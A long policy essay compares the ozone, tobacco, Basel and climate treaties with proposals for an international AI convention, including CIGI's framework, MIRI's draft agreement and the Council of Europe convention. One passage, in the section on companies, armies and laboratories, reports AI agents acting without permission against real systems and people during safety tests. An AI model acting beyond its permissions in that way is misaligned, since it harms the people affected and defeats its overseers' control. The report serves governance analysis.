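Scientists had warned about the ozone layer well before diplomats met in Vienna. In the early 1970s James Lovelock found that nearly all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Companies used these gases in products such as spray cans and refrigerators. According to Maxwell (1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont's strategy, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested in 1974 that chlorine from CFCs could significantly thin the ozone layer.

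Damage to the ozone layer was still only a prediction when states signed the Vienna convention. Two months later, in May 1985, the British Antarctic Survey reported ozone levels over Antarctica far lower than anyone had predicted. Capital Chemist credits the news of an ozone "hole" with increasing the pressure for a ban and speeding up the talks. The method worked here as its defenders hope, because the convention already gave governments a forum for discussing the new evidence. The Vienna conference had also given negotiators a subject and a target date by asking for a CFC protocol in 1987 if possible.

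Industry also helped. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, accepted that its product was depleting ozone and saw a business opportunity in substitutes. American consumers had already turned away from spray cans containing CFCs, so defending those products was less profitable. A company that expects to sell the replacement has much less reason to fight a ban, and may even want one that applies to its competitors.

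The Montreal Protocol's other large advantage was that the United States gained from acting. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that American governments accepted that protocol and rejected Kyoto because the perceived costs and benefits were so different. Sunstein notes that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States, even if others did not cut theirs. This removed the usual difficulty with a global problem, where each government hopes the others will pay to solve it. The United States had no such incentive to cut greenhouse gases.

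Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, objects that the comparison underestimates how much broader the climate problem is. Many more activities cause it, and governments need a much wider range of measures to deal with it. He also distrusts cost-benefit analysis. The disagreement matters less here than it did to Magraw and Sunstein, because on either account one would expect quick agreement on ozone and slow agreement on climate.

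*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) recalls Sunstein's observation that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting substances, and that the two later swapped positions on greenhouse gases. National character therefore does not explain the difference, and a government that resists one AI protocol might support another. This modestly supports CIGI's long list of subjects, because a state with nothing to gain from the first protocol could still have a reason to stay in the convention for a later one.

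### How much of this holds for AI?

AI developers are about as concentrated as the CFC makers were. A few companies build the most advanced systems, and they depend on a few chip suppliers, so negotiators would know whom to regulate. But AI is easier to supply across borders than CFCs were. Maxwell explains that CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them close to their large markets. A government that wanted to control CFCs could find many of the factories on its own territory. An AI company can serve customers on another continent from a single data centre, and if a model's weights are public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

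AI has no counterpart to the ozone hole so far. Measurements of the hole showed damage already under way and pointed to a short list of chemicals. The nearest equivalent is the British institute's cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which are alarming but show an ability rather than a harm. Governments can disagree about whether the same test result calls for a licence or a ban. A serious accident might make governments more focused, and a standing conference could then save months of arguing about where to meet, but it is uncomfortable for a plan to rely on an accident.

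The commercial conditions are worse. DuPont could give up one product and sell another to the same customers. A company told that its next model is too dangerous to build has no obvious substitute to offer. Safer models might be a substitute if customers would pay more for them, and a developer ahead on safety methods might then welcome strict licensing. Banning the most capable systems completely, or transferring them to an international laboratory, would leave the company with nothing to sell in their place.

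A leading AI power would gain to some extent by acting alone. If an American company is the most likely to lose control of a dangerous system, the United States protects its own citizens by regulating that company, whatever China does. However, it also risks falling behind, and a foreign system could still cause the same catastrophe. Whether acting alone is worthwhile depends on how a government rates the danger from its own developers against the danger from a rival, and governments differ widely on that. Ozone protection raised no comparable fear, because a country that stopped making CFCs did not expect its rivals to use them to dominate it.

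AI as a whole resembles climate change in its breadth. It already affects most industries, and CIGI's nine subjects range from military systems to freedom of thought. The Safety Protocol is closer to the ozone model because its strictest rules would cover only a few systems and developers. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, mentions one expert who thinks the Montreal Protocol's success casts doubt on the integrated approach to climate change. If that is right, the protocol's narrow scope did more for ozone than the convention it was adopted under, and states might do as well with a separate treaty on dangerous AI. The main contribution of an AI framework convention would then be to cover the other subjects.

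### The tobacco convention did not wait

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty suggests another way to avoid the delay. States adopted it in May 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005. Some of its duties are loose. Article 6, for example, names taxes, price policies and limits on duty-free sales as measures that governments "may" use, and leaves them free to choose others.

Other parts of the founding text are much firmer. A party has three years to require health warnings that cover at least 30 per cent of a packet's main surfaces, and five years to ban tobacco advertising, or to restrict it if its constitution does not allow a complete ban.

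States adopted the first protocol, against the illicit trade in tobacco, in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018, thirteen years after the convention. If the convention had left packet warnings and advertising to a protocol on the same timetable, no party would have owed those duties until 2018. Because the convention itself contained them, governments had to act fairly quickly even though the first protocol was slow.

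The tobacco negotiators had an easier subject. The medical evidence was decades old, and several countries had already tried the measures at home. A government that puts warnings on cigarettes also protects its own people without its neighbours' help. Fewer AI rules have a record like that, but those that do, such as outside testing of models before release, are better candidates for a founding text than untried limits.

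### What six protocols can show

There are too few cases to estimate the odds that an AI protocol would arrive in three years or in twenty. The ozone convention shows that starting with a framework need not delay detailed rules for a decade, but the climate and biodiversity conventions show that regular meetings alone do not produce such rules quickly.

It is harder to tell whether the method caused any of the delays. States choose framework conventions for problems they already disagree on, so those problems might have taken just as long under another kind of treaty. Detailed treaties have a mixed record too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and was in force by March 1970, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, finished in 1996, has never entered into force.

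The sample is also biased because it contains only conventions that states concluded and that later gained a protocol. It leaves out, for instance, the framework convention for nanotechnology that legal scholars proposed and governments never negotiated. Counting such failures would make the method look worse, though counting failed piecemeal treaties would make that approach look worse too.

These dates measure legal progress, not results. The ozone treaties do well on both. GESDA reports that production of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98 per cent over the following decades, and the UN ozone secretariat's *Treaties and Decisions* page records that in September 2009 the convention and its protocol became the first UN treaties that every country had ratified. The Paris Agreement took less time than the Montreal Protocol to go from agreed text to entry into force, but few people would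 call it more effective.

### Thirty months in AI

If an AI protocol matched the best case in the table, it would follow its convention after thirty months. How far might the technology advance in that time?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

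If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 8.3 times during thirty months of negotiations, growing roughly 320-fold. It would rise from 27 hours, or three to four days' work, to some 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

That calculation illustrates how long the talks are and is not a prediction. Over the eleven years between the climate convention's entry into force and the Kyoto Protocol's, the same calculation gives 36 doublings and a task that would take one person around a billion years. No trend of this kind continues indefinitely, and the calculation does not show when this one will stop.

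There is also some doubt about what the trend measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire, rather than an experienced team member, two hours. Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

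Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For September 2026 the extrapolation implies a horizon of 26.7 hours at a success rate of 80 per cent. He puts that at 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real work and 177 times that for Google's, which would make the real horizons about twelve and nine minutes. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability rather than taking it from METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to picture an AI employee working alone for four years.

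Equal multiples of the time horizon do not mean equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Eight future doublings could represent more or less improvement than the last eight.

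The doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Even a difference of 10 per cent matters, because it compounds. Over thirty months, the horizon would grow about 190-fold if the doubling time were 10 per cent longer than 3.6 months, and about 610-fold if it were 10 per cent shorter. The horizons were less stable. One plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but on the current trend that is only about four months of progress.

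A limit set at the start of treaty negotiations could be out of date before they end. Negotiators might decide at their first meeting that a model would need an international licence once its time horizon reached forty hours, a normal working week. On METR's trend, the best public models would pass that limit in about two months, and the negotiators would spend the remaining twenty-eight months discussing a limit that no longer separated the most advanced systems from the rest. Even if progress slowed so much that time horizons took a year to double, the models would pass it in about seven months. The ozone negotiators didn't have this problem, because the CFCs they set out to control in 1985 had not changed by the time they signed the protocol in 1987.

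## Could a founding treaty be more specific from the start?

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed rules in the founding text on the issues where states already agree. They think an AI framework convention without such rules could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. With the extra detail, however, some governments would refuse to join and the others would need longer to agree on a text.

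The proposed convention would cover many subjects, including banned systems, safety standards, joint research and emergencies. How detailed it is on each would depend on political will and technical certainty.

### Detailed rules where states agree

The detailed duties would bind every party from the first day. Villalobos and Maas suggest bans on building or deploying highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might be misaligned, or would be very easy to misuse widely. They hope for agreement because of UN resolutions and what they see as a growing view among governments and experts that some kinds of AI should be illegal.

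The ban on long-range planning is harder to defend now than when they were writing in 2024. Companies now sell models for software tasks that would take a skilled person days. The ban could therefore cover the main products of every leading developer, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept it. A narrower red line, such as one against systems that copy themselves without permission, would deter fewer countries from joining.

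The Basel Convention on hazardous waste shows that states can gain by settling part of a subject early. Its rules on shipments have bound the parties since 1992, whereas the deferred protocol on liability is still not in force and, according to the Pacific environmental body SPREP, has 12 of the 20 ratifications it needs. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the hybrid design, because liability was the harder issue.

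Detail also takes time to negotiate. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, negotiated a framework convention on AI between 2022 and 2024. According to Digital Watch, an expert who helped shape the text said it rests on abstract principles because the negotiators were short of time. Disagreement probably contributed to the abstraction too. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) credits the negotiators' compromises with making the treaty accessible to countries around the world, but expects exemptions such as the one for national security to weaken it.

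### Protocols that states must negotiate

Villalobos and Maas would also list future protocols in the convention and oblige the parties to negotiate them, perhaps by set dates. The list would stay open so that states could add unforeseen problems. CIGI's nine subjects are only illustrative, but such a clause could require talks on safety to begin within six months and talks on sharing benefits within a year. A country like Malawi would then at least know that talks on the subject it cared about would take place.

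However, a duty to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree. Article 12 of the Basel Convention required the parties to cooperate on a liability protocol "as soon as practicable", but they took ten years to adopt one. Article 6 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to pursue disarmament talks in good faith since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. A target date may help when other conditions are favourable. The ozone negotiators met their 1987 target for a protocol on CFCs, although nothing obliged them to.

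How many governments stayed out would depend on which protocols the treaty listed. A government that expected to lose from a protocol on military AI would try to keep that subject off the list, and might not join the convention if it failed. Other governments would want to add their own subjects, and a longer list would strain small foreign ministries. Setting dates for only two or three protocols would avoid some of these problems.

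Drafters could also attach a consequence to a missed deadline, such as a limit on training that applies until states agree on a protocol. Governments opposed to the limit would then have a reason to bargain instead of stalling. But negotiators would have to agree on the limit first, which might be almost as hard as agreeing on the protocol.

### Checks that the conference can extend

Framework conventions usually leave verification to protocols. Villalobos and Maas want an existing or new institution to be able to check compliance immediately. They suggest that if governments won't accept this, the founding text should include a basic verification system, which the conference of the parties could develop by decision without governments having to ratify a new treaty.

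The convention might begin by requiring each party to report every year on its largest AI data centres. The conference of the parties could later prescribe a common format for the reports, then send experts to question governments about their figures. The climate convention developed in roughly this way. It required parties to report their emissions, and its conference later added detailed guidelines and expert reviews.

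A conference can add only so much to a treaty this way. When the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted wider access to nuclear sites after discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme, it had to ask each state to accept an additional protocol, and some never did. An AI conference would probably also need each state's consent again if it moved from reading reports to inspecting data centres.

Even a modest system of checks could deter some governments from joining, because they wouldn't know how far the conference might later expand it. The founding text could set a ceiling, for example by ruling out unannounced visits without a new treaty. That would make it easier to join, but the conference could then do little about a party that filed false reports.

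### Market access and shared benefits

The remaining option is to use economic incentives. Parties could give a country access to their markets only if it met international standards on managing AI risks. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent, because it restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with states outside it. Parties could also share certain benefits of AI only with countries that kept to the treaty. The nuclear non-proliferation regime works partly this way, since countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards can get help with civilian nuclear technology.

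Villalobos and Maas cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that economic incentives make treaties more effective. The treaties that generally worked in that review were those about trade and finance, which doesn't show that adding a trade clause would make a safety treaty effective.

Shared benefits would mainly attract countries without advanced AI companies. Malawi could gain a lot from subsidised computing power, whereas the United States already has the chips, the models and a large home market. Losing access to foreign markets would matter more to American companies. Some might follow the treaty's standards to keep their foreign customers even if their government stayed out, as companies outside the European Union often follow its rules.

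The countries that closed their markets would also face risks, since excluded countries might retaliate or bring a case under trade law. Governments that already object to export controls might refuse to join. Negotiations would also take a long time, because trade ministries would want a say in what had started as a safety treaty.

### A treaty written out in full

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence under present conditions, has published a draft agreement far more specific than a hybrid convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each.

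The main limit is on training compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train a model. Parties would have to ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model, so the ban would have covered a run of that size from the start. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

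The draft also has a timetable:

- within 120 days of entry into force, each party finds every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), moves them to declared sites and submits a register of them;
- after that, it updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving AI chips;
- if the agreement's council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the government grants access within 24 hours, though no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

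The United States would spend its first four months as a party to MIRI's draft searching the country for computer chips, whereas under the CIGI convention it could spend that time preparing for a meeting.

Scher and colleagues want readers to treat their numbers "only as guesses" and say that many would need further study. They think such details could plausibly be left out of the agreement, as in the nuclear regime, where each country settles the specifics of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. They kept the numbers in to make the text feel concrete, but they leave several matters to unwritten annexes, including a more precise definition of an AI chip. They expect that states would divide the agreement's contents among several agreements.

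A negotiated version might therefore be much shorter than the draft. It would still differ from CIGI's founding treaty if it kept the ban on superintelligence and the duty to limit training. States can move a number to an annex without weakening the duty much, but moving the duty itself to an optional protocol would let a party avoid it altogether.

A specific text also does not mean that states would commit quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They sketch a possible path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China and limited disclosures, and reaches the full agreement only at the fourth of five stages. Governments would start with commitments about as soft as those in a framework convention, but they would know what the final treaty was supposed to contain.

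### Annexes that parties can change by vote

Negotiators often put a treaty's lists and technical standards in annexes, which have an easier amendment procedure than the main text. A state accepts this procedure when it ratifies the treaty, so later changes to an annex can bind it without another ratification.

Under the Basel Convention, the parties try to agree on a change to an annex by consensus. If that fails, three quarters of those present and voting can adopt it. The treaty's custodian then notifies every party, and after six months the change takes effect for all of them except those that have objected in writing. An amendment to the main text, by contrast, binds only the parties that ratify it, and only once enough have done so.

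Changes to a treaty's annexes can take effect much faster than changes to its main text. In 2019 the parties to the Basel Convention changed three annexes to bring more plastic waste under its controls. vLex's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) lists an official notice of the changes issued on 24 September 2019 and another confirming their entry into force issued on 30 March 2020. A 1995 amendment to the main text, intended to stop richer countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones, entered into force on 5 December 2019, more than 24 years after the parties adopted it. The treaty database InforMEA lists 104 parties to that amendment.

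The procedure explains only some of that gap. The export ban was more controversial, partly because some developing countries wanted to keep importing waste from which they could recover valuable metals. The parties also argued for years about how to count the required ratifications, since the number of parties had grown after they adopted the ban. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid that argument by stating clearly in the text how ratifications are counted.

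The right to object makes annexes easier to accept but leaves gaps. If the parties to an AI treaty added a dangerous ability to the list of those requiring outside testing, the country most likely to object would be the one whose company had just built a model with that ability. The Montreal Protocol is stricter. Two thirds of its parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can vote to speed up cuts to substances it already controls, and the new schedule binds even parties that voted against it.

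Governments would probably accept such votes on test methods, but they would be more reluctant to let others vote on the boundaries of CIGI's risk tiers, because those boundaries could determine whether their companies' products were legal.

MIRI's draft makes changes easier by giving very few states a say. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could alter the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus. The two countries could also amend the main articles for everyone. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Changes would be fast if Washington and Beijing agreed, but every other government that joined would be accepting future duties on which it had no vote.

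### One duty in three versions

Suppose negotiators want companies to assess the risks of their most powerful AI systems. The three clauses below are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the proposals.

- **General duty:** "Each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that developers assess the risks of advanced AI systems."
- **Duty with an annex:** "Each party shall ensure that developers assess every type of system listed in Annex 1, before training and before release, by the methods in Annex 2. The conference of the parties may amend either annex by a three-quarters majority. An amendment binds each party after six months unless that party objects in writing."
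- **Duty with fixed numbers:** "Each party shall ensure that no developer begins a training run above 10²⁵ operations until 60 days after it has submitted an independent risk assessment to the secretariat."

The table is based on a hypothetical treaty with 100 parties, all of which vote. Amendments to its main text need 75 ratifications to take effect, under a rule like Basel's.

| Version | Who must agree to a change | What happens to a party that disagrees |
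|---|---|---|
| General duty | Each government can change its own measures alone. New treaty wording needs 75 ratifications | It keeps its own measures |
| Duty with an annex | 75 parties, voting at the conference | It can object within six months and keep the old annex |
| Duty with fixed numbers | 75 parties, each of which must ratify the change | It does not ratify, and the old numbers still apply to it |

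Most governments could agree to the general duty at once, because they could carry it out in very different ways. One might accept a company's own tests, and another might require an outside audit. The Council of Europe's treaty raises this problem. CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) noted of the draft text that the method for assessing AI systems would not be binding and that states would have no further obligation to align their assessments.

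The fixed version is the easiest to check, because the company either submitted its assessment 60 days before a run of that size or didn't. But the number would become less useful each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. After three years, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to build a system that would have needed 27 times as many when states agreed on the clause. Developers could then stay below the limit while building systems the negotiators had meant to cover, and the parties might still be collecting ratifications for a lower limit.

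The annex would let the parties lower the limit at their next meeting, or replace it with a list of abilities if tests became reliable enough. The main drawback is that a government has to decide whether to join without knowing what the annex will contain in five years. The right to object reduces that risk, but it also lets the government avoid a new rule that others wanted it to follow.

The annex version seems the best compromise for this duty. The duty to assess is unlikely to become outdated, but the list of systems and the methods almost certainly will. Negotiators would still need to agree on the first edition of each annex, because an empty one would reduce the clause to a promise to negotiate.

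### How does a limit end?

The terms of withdrawal matter more when a treaty's duties are more detailed. A government that has capped its companies' training runs will want to know when the cap might end, which is less of a concern if it has promised only to attend meetings. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this question for a limit on training compute accepted by China and the NATO countries. He found that the earlier weapons, climate and ozone treaties he surveyed mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave, and that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

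States have to agree on why they adopted a limit to decide when to relax it. Suppose one government joined because it feared losing control of AI and another because it feared mass unemployment. If researchers then found a reliable way to control advanced systems, the first would want to relax the limit and the second would not. An objective like CIGI's "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI would support either position. A narrower objective would make it easier to decide when to relax the limit, but it might put off governments that had other reasons for joining.

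Finke proposes imposing the limit immediately and setting the conditions for relaxing it later, whereas the ozone convention left the limits for later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to address AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

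This favors governments that want to resume larger training runs. Because an extension needs agreement, such a government could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to pass. Its companies could use the time to prepare, a problem Finke acknowledges with fixed time limits in general. If the limit continued by default instead, a cautious government could keep it in place indefinitely, so fewer states would join.

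Finke would also let a party leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member with a longer notice period might fall behind before it could respond. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

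Scher and colleagues worry more about states that leave. Their draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice. During that time, it must remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that took these terms seriously would think hard before joining. The terms might also be difficult to enforce against the United States or China, which could keep the chips.

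Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. CIGI's outline does not specify withdrawal terms, so negotiators would need to add them.

A state also loses more by leaving a hybrid convention. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, but it remained a party to the climate convention. If Kyoto's emissions targets had been in the convention itself, Canada would have had to give up its seat in the wider talks to escape them. Putting firm AI limits in the founding treaty would likewise discourage withdrawal, but a government that expected to want out might never join. Drafters could instead let a party withdraw from one chapter while keeping its place in the conference, which would give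 it much the same choice as an optional protocol.

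## How do the proposals compare with what governments have agreed?

Governments have negotiated one framework convention on AI, under the Council of Europe, but it is not yet in force. It would require more of its parties from the first day than the CIGI convention would, but it lets each government choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. Globally, governments have so far agreed on meetings, a scientific panel and general statements, but not on rules.

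### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and covers AI systems from design to retirement.

Each party must put a set of principles into practice, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. For most of them, it must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government whose existing laws are adequate need not pass new ones. Some clauses are weaker. For example, a party "shall" have measures to protect privacy but is only "called upon" to set up supervised environments where developers can test new systems.

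The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to pick out suspicious claims and wrongly stops a family's payments. The government must make sure that the agency documents the system and that the family can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. A party must provide remedies only as far as its other international obligations require them and its legal system allows.

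Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout the system's life and, "where appropriate", include testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it thinks incompatible with human rights. Unlike the Munich Convention, the treaty itself bans no uses, so two parties could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

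A party must also give one or more independent domestic bodies the power and resources to oversee compliance. It must submit its first report to the other parties within two years.

### Companies, armies and laboratories

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that declaration at any time.

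The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. If a bank's AI system refused a customer a loan and the customer suspected discrimination, Norway would have to apply the treaty's rules on remedies to the bank, while Ukraine could decide for itself what remedy the customer was owed.

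The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though such activities must still respect international law. It therefore leaves out most of what CIGI would leave to a possible protocol on military AI.

Research and development are also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore not normally apply to a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house, whereas CIGI's Safety Protocol is meant to control development itself. The exception for testing may matter more than the drafters expected. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers reported AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose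 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A party could reasonably treat such tests as covered by the treaty.

### What the conference of the parties can do

Once the treaty is in force, its conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret the text, help settle disputes, share information and decide the format of national reports. It can also consider additions to the treaty. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, but the treaty does not specify those issues or set any dates.

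The conference cannot change the parties' duties. An amendment needs approval from the Committee of Ministers, where the Council of Europe's 46 member governments sit, and takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single party could block it. The treaty also has no annexes, so the conference lacks the quicker procedure that parties to the Basel Convention use to update their lists of waste. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, says the conference could adopt protocols or amendments, but the treaty does not give it that power.

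A country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the negotiations, such as China or Malawi, can join the treaty only by invitation, and every existing party must consent, so a single party could keep it out. This contradicts GPPi's description of the treaty as universally open and the statement by Cass-Beggs and colleagues that all countries would be able to join.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

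Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. Fifteen signatories are members of the Council of Europe. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

The EU is the only signatory that has ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, but its ratification counts as only one.

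The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Only the EU has ratified so far, and it is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from member states. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would bind its first parties on 1 April 2027.

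A low threshold, the obvious remedy for slow ratification, would not guarantee the CIGI convention a quick start. More than two years after the AI convention opened for signature, it had one of the five ratifications it needs, while the ozone convention got its required twenty in just over three years. The AI convention may still reach five, and GPPi thinks it will.

### How the negotiators narrowed the text

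GPPi's study, based on interviews, describes talks dominated by the United States and the European Commission. The Commission slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still working on its own AI Act. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023 and ended a year later.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default but allow governments to exempt them. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, since Congress had not decided how to regulate the industry. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them. The Americans largely won, but the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare what it will do about companies. GPPi describes the result as an opt-in, in which each party chooses whether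 to apply the treaty to companies, though a party that does not opt in must still address the risks they create.

The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted to include it, partly because governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The two strongest negotiators thus each removed the subject that was politically unacceptable at home.

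Officials from many countries also resisted detailed rules on research, fearing they would hold back innovation. Civil society groups asked for duties that applied from the design stage onwards, and for outright bans. Although 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in the plenary meetings, governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. Campaigners did win Article 16's requirement to assess impacts. Companies had less to fight for, and their attendance fell considerably once a working draft appeared in July 2023.

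The concession to Washington secured a US signature, but the United States will probably not become a party. In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell (2025) thinks it highly unlikely that the country will ratify under President Trump, and fears that other governments will follow its example. Other countries are still left with the weaker text. CIGI's plan relies on light founding duties to bring in reluctant powers, and this case suggests that a government that does not want to join may stay out anyway. It is only one case, though, and negotiators could not control the change of president.

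### No duty aimed at general-purpose models

The CIGI paper and the UN expert panel are mainly concerned with general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Schwab and colleagues studied how these models are governed in twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that have influence over how people use AI but no leading developer of their own. Eight of them had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention, but doing so gave none of them a duty directed at general-purpose models. The treaty's definition and its Article 16 cover AI systems in general, and the text does not mention loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction.

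The treaty would cover a general-purpose model that a ministry used to process asylum claims, just as it would any other system. A lawyer could also argue that a model capable of helping to start a pandemic threatens the right to life, and that Article 16 already obliges each party to manage that risk. But the treaty gives no tests, limits or common standards for such a model, so each government would decide for itself what managing the risk involved.

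National law does not fill the gap. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction they studied outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Their sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

### Item by item

The table sets the treaty beside the CIGI convention without its protocols.

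| Element | Council of Europe convention | CIGI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | "Beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity |
| Systems covered | Any AI system that could interfere with those values | Mainly advanced AI, without a definition |
| Duties on each party | Protect rights, offer remedies and manage risks | Make some effort on AI challenges and take part in procedures |
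| Private companies | Each party must address their risks but chooses how | No duties before a protocol |
| Military AI | Outside the treaty | Subject of a possible protocol |
| Systems in development | Mostly exempt | Left to the Safety Protocol, which would cover them |
| Reports | First report within two years | Some form of review, with no terms yet |
| Disputes | Negotiation or another peaceful method the parties choose | Some procedure, not yet chosen |
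| Later agreements | Possible, with no subjects named | Nine suggested protocols |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | Not specified |
| Entry into force | Five ratifications | Not specified |
| Withdrawal | About three months' notice | Not specified |

The Council of Europe's treaty goes further than CIGI's proposed convention on what a government owes people today. It creates duties to identifiable people, such as a family whose payments stopped, and CIGI's convention has nothing comparable. The treaty also contains most of the clauses that CIGI's outline lacks. Negotiators of a global convention could borrow its wording on reports or withdrawal, though they would do well to avoid its rule on amendments.

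CIGI's outline is wider in other respects. It would cover the sharing of AI's benefits, whereas the European treaty only encourages digital skills and cooperation and does not promise poorer countries money or computing power. CIGI's outline also lists the subjects of future negotiations. These differences come more from the two bodies' aims than from how ambitious they are, since the Council of Europe wanted to apply existing human rights to AI and CIGI wants to prepare for systems that might endanger everyone.

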